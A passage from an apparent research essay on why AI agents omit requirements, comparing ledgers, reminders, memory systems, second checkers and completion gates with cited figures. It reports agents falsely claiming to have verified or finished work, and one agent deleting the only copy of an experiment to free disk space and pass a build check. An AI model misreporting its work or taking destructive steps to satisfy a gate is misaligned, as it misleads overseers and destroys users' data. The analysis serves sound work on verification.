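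Reminders from a weak model can do harm. On another set of tasks, the number solved fell from 56 to 54 when an untrained Qwen model with 27 billion parameters acted as the memory agent, and rose to 58 only after training. The prompted version also calls a leading model at every step, and some of its reminders caused needless checking.

### A written list of pending work

In one of the eight set-ups that Liu and Gabriel tested on their simulated week, the agent kept a ledger. This was a list in its context window of each pending intention, the cue or time for it, and whether it was done. Other set-ups prompted the agent to check its information sources every hour or half-hour. The published totals make it possible to separate missed tasks from false alarms. If H is the number of due tasks completed, A the number of false alarms and D the number of due tasks, the formula for the F1 score used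 in that test rearranges to:

H = F1 × (A + D) / (2 − F1)

Each of the eight models had 81 scored tasks, so D is 648. With the ledger, the eight runs together scored 62.8 per cent and produced 134 false alarms, so H is 0.628 × 782 / 1.372, or about 358. The table gives the same calculation for every set-up.

| Set-up | Due tasks completed (of 648) | False alarms | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
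| No help | 358 | 199 | 60.0 |
| Ledger | 358 | 134 | 62.8 |
| Regular prompts the agent can switch on | 398 | 178 | 65.1 |
| Automatic prompt every hour | 378 | 422 | 56.6 |
| Automatic prompt every half-hour | 394 | 489 | 57.8 |
| Coordinator with three helpers | 274 | 273 | 45.2 |
| The same group, by majority vote | 309 | 655 | 37.2 |
| The same group, by unanimous vote | 229 | 279 | 35.3 |

The ledger reduced false alarms by a third but did not help the agents complete more due tasks. On tasks that lasted more than a day, where one would expect a list to help most, agents with the ledger completed 37.5 per cent and agents without help 44.6 per cent. The difference is only four tasks in 56 and may be chance, but there is no sign that writing intentions down prevented omissions.

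Automatic prompts have the opposite problem. With a prompt every half-hour, the agents completed about 36 more due tasks than with no help, but they also took 290 more actions that were not due, or about eight false alarms for each extra success. In the password-reset task, a false alarm might mean that the agent removes the email setting while it is still running tests, which would send mail to real customers.

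No set-up was best for every model. GPT-5.3-Codex and Mistral Large scored highest with no help. Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen3-14B did best with the ledger, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B with prompts they could switch on, and Qwen3-32B with the half-hourly prompt. Which set-up has the highest overall average also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B's very large improvement in a single run. Without that model, the ledger averages 65.0 per cent, the optional prompts 64.1 and no help 62.6.

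Bei and colleagues later tested PRO-MEMORY, their system for tracking pending intentions, and Wu and colleagues' memory agent on the same simulated week. Each cell in the table shows missed tasks out of 81, followed by false alarms.

| Model | No memory system | Memory agent | PRO-MEMORY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46, 18 | 26, 7 | 20, 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37, 46 | 33, 13 | 26, 6 |
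| GPT-4o | 47, 19 | 33, 7 | 30, 5 |

Unlike automatic prompts, both systems reduced misses and false alarms at the same time. In one example, the agent had to call an insurance desk at a set time, but the user later cancelled the call. PRO-MEMORY removed the intention to call and stayed silent when the time came, while a competing system that only retrieved related memories suggested making the cancelled call.

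On the two Claude models, PRO-MEMORY received feedback from the test's own scoring after each simulated day and used it to guide later decisions. A working agent would rarely have this advantage. On GPT-4o, PRO-MEMORY ran without the feedback and had only three fewer misses and two fewer false alarms than the memory agent. The memory agent did, however, use 1.28 times as many tokens as PRO-MEMORY on Sonnet and 1.91 times as many on Haiku.

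These tests concern errands that come due during a week, whereas Wang and colleagues tested a list of requirements for a single job, which is closer to the password-reset task. For each requirement, the agent records what would count as completing it, what information it has found and what is still missing. The harness shows the agent the latest version of the list at every step. On their 380 tasks, the list alone raised the average score of Gemini 3 Flash from 55.6 to 60.1 out of 100, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.9 to 64.2. Flash took almost twice as long per task with the list (551 seconds instead of 301).

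The complete system also replaced images, recordings and videos the agent had already inspected with short notes, which made it cheaper to run than a system with neither feature. Removing the list from the complete system lowered the scores by 3.6 and 1.7 points. Among the errors the list was meant to prevent, requirement omissions were the most common. But the comparison reports total scores, so it does not show how many fewer requirements agents dropped with the list.

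### Items marked done without evidence

A list works poorly as a check when the agent that does the work also decides which items are done. Suppose the agent building the password reset writes down all eight requirements. It requests a reset link, finds the email in the test mailbox and marks "send the link by email" as done. This shows only that email reaches the test mailbox. If compaction removes the test results but keeps the list, the agent can't tell from its context which items it tested and which it only wrote code for. It sees all eight items marked as done and reports that the feature is finished. Surgical teams can likewise tick every box on a form without carrying out the checks.

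Keeping the requirements in view does not solve this. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined an agent harness called openJiuwen on 63 command-line tasks, and the harness had to compress its context in only one. Yet in every closing report examined for this problem, the agent claimed to have verified each requirement. In three cases, it had noticed a discrepancy but attributed it to something other than the finished work, such as a fault in its own test or behaviour that existed before it started. None of the harnesses in the study showed the agent the criteria for success, so it had to invent its own test and produce its own evidence.

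Failed runs also often end with the agent falsely claiming to have finished. In *CURA* (August 2026), a study of agents that operate computers, one agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed to have finished in 64 of those failures (90 per cent). A check that runs whenever an agent makes this claim could therefore have caught most of them.

The instructions in that check affect what the agent finds. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two messages that a harness can send when the model first tries to stop. The first is an instruction to re-read every change and look for mistakes and missed requirements. The second is an instruction to run what the agent changed as a user would, read the actual output, and report as "unverified" anything it cannot run. In the password-reset task, re-reading the code would probably reveal nothing wrong with the email feature. If the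 agent instead requested a reset link as a customer would, it would see the email arrive in the test mailbox, but it would still have to realize that a real customer would receive nothing.

### A second checker

The easiest check is to have the same model review its own work, but this is often the least independent option. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had not looked at every file still claimed a complete review more than half the time, although the evidence was in front of them. If a model overlooked the email setting because it treated the feature as finished when the tests passed, asking it to look again may produce the same judgement.

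A different model is not necessarily a better checker. The leading models that Rahman and colleagues tested usually failed to locate the first mistake in a run. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model was biased, either flagging correct runs too often or missing real failures. The larger models were no better than the smaller ones.

Training did help. Rahman and colleagues used the human labels to train Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, to judge each step of a run. Agents then made several attempts at each task, and Scout chose one. The table compares the success rate of the chosen attempts with that of a single attempt.

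| Tasks | One attempt | Scout's choice | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line jobs | 81.8 per cent | 90.2 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Software repairs | 75.6 per cent | 78.0 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Analyses of biological data | 50.1 per cent | 53.2 per cent | 6 per cent |

Scout was better at choosing among finished attempts than any of the leading models. But choosing an attempt is different from finding what is missing in one. It requires several runs for each task, and it cannot help if every attempt leaves out the same requirement. Scout had also trained on command-line and coding runs, and the gains were smallest on analyses of biological data, the only kind of task it had not seen in training.

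Like the sensors in an electronic checklist, a program that tests the result does not rely on the agent's expectations. However, it checks only what its author thought to include. If the agent writes its own tests for the password reset, it may omit the email setting for the same reason that it left the setting in place.

None of these studies compares the model that did the work, a separate model and a program as checkers of the same unfinished work. That comparison would need runs with known omissions and a record of how many of them each checker found, how many false alarms it raised and how much it cost to run.

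### What a check adds to the eight-requirement task

Suppose again that an agent meets each of the eight requirements 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so that 78 per cent of runs are complete. A checker looks at the finished work, and the agent fixes whatever it finds. If the checker catches 70 per cent of omissions, the chance of missing a requirement falls from 3 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and the share of complete runs becomes:

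(1 − 0.03 × 0.3)^8 = 0.991^8 ≈ 0.93

If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and catches only 20 per cent, the result is:

(1 − 0.03 × 0.8)^8 = 0.976^8 ≈ 0.82

The first checker removes about two-thirds of the incomplete runs, and the second removes less than a fifth. Repeating the weaker check would raise the share of complete runs from 82 to about 86 per cent if the second pass found different omissions from the first, but would leave it at 82 if it found only the same ones. A single checker would have to catch about 79 per cent of omissions to raise the share to 95 per cent.

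False alarms reduce these gains. Suppose the checker also objects to 5 per cent of the requirements the agent has met, and one in ten of the needless repairs breaks something. About a third of runs would then receive at least one mistaken objection. The better checker would raise the share of complete runs to 89 per cent instead of 93, and the weaker one to 79 per cent, barely more than with no checker.

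The benefit of a check also depends on which requirements it covers. In the uneven version of the task, the agent meets the first seven requirements 99 per cent of the time and removes the email setting 80 per cent of the time, so about 75 per cent of runs are complete. Automated tests that caught every omission among the first seven would raise the share of complete runs only to 80 per cent. A check that covered only the email setting and caught 70 per cent of the omissions there would raise it to 88 per cent. A short script that reads the setting before the agent may finish could therefore improve completion more than a thorough set of tests for the feature.

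The measured gains suggest that some real checkers are nearer the weak end, although the comparison is rough. The memory agent reduced Sonnet's failures on the command-line jobs by 13 per cent and Opus's by 4 per cent. Many of the original failures were probably too difficult for the models to fix even with a perfect reminder, so the memory agent could have caught a much larger share of the omissions.

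### Refusing to accept "done"

The two messages in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* are late reminders rather than interlocks, because the harness accepts the next attempt to stop, regardless of what the agent did in between. An interlock would keep the run going until something other than the agent's own claim showed that the work was finished.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness of this kind. It divides a job into steps and attaches a gate, such as a test, to each one. A step counts as done only when its gate has recorded a pass, whatever the agent claims. The paper proves that a run cannot report completion unless every step has such a record, but the work may still be incorrect because a gate may test the wrong thing. The harness also halts a job that stops making progress, because an agent that cannot pass a gate would otherwise keep trying.

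A gate can also fail unnoticed, as the takeoff warning did at Detroit. The experiment script in *Bounded Loops* guards against this before it reports results. It runs one job that should finish and another that should stall, and stops if either gives the wrong outcome. Without this check, a script that ran nothing would appear to confirm every prediction.

*Mingbird* (2026), a harness for small models, performs six actions when an agent tries to finish:

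- It refuses to stop if the agent has done no work.
- It runs the project's tests.
- It compares the agent's summary with the files.
- It checks whether the plan is complete.
- It reminds the agent to update its to-do list.
- It shows the agent the original task again.

The gate runs tests only if the working folder contains a test file. Without one, the remaining checks depend more on what the agent has written about its own work. An audit of the software also found that a switch meant to turn off its protection against repetitive loops turned off only one part of it. Any experiment that relied on the switch would have underestimated the whole feature's effect, so researchers who compare a harness with and without a gate need to check that the gate is fully off.

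*CURA* tested a gate that decides, before the agent starts, whether a task is possible. It refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones, and the 20 refusals together cost less than one average task. The agent attempted the other seven impossible tasks and falsely claimed to have completed all of them. A gate can therefore be accurate and cheap, but recognizing an impossible task is a different problem from noticing a missing requirement.

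Requiring an agent to pass a test before it finishes also gives it a reason to pass by any means. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room. The run counted as solved, and a gate that checked only whether the project built would have accepted it.

A fair test of an interlock would run the same model on the same tasks with the gate on and off, count the dropped requirements and record any damage. No such test seems to have been published, so the case for strict interlocks rests mainly on results from people playing Byrne and Davis's redesigned game and on the help that failing tests seem to give agents.

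### Remedies without a controlled test

Several other human remedies also seem to lack a controlled test on agents. Researchers do not appear to have compared a reminder at the start of a task with the same reminder just before the final message, which would show whether timing matters. They also do not appear to have measured the effect of a harness that requires evidence for every item an agent marks as done, or of a separate model that goes through a list with the agent and looks at the actual files, as two pilots go through a checklist and look at the controls. Holding back a user's new message until the agent has finished the current item, the counterpart of the nurses' vests, seems untested too.

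Changing the order of the work may be the easiest fix to try. In the password-reset task, the company could make the test-mailbox setting expire after an hour, or have the command that publishes the feature also remove the setting. The agent would then have no separate last step to forget. Byrne and Davis eliminated an omission in their game with a similar change, but they tested people rather than agents. A setting that expires too early could also send test emails to real customers.
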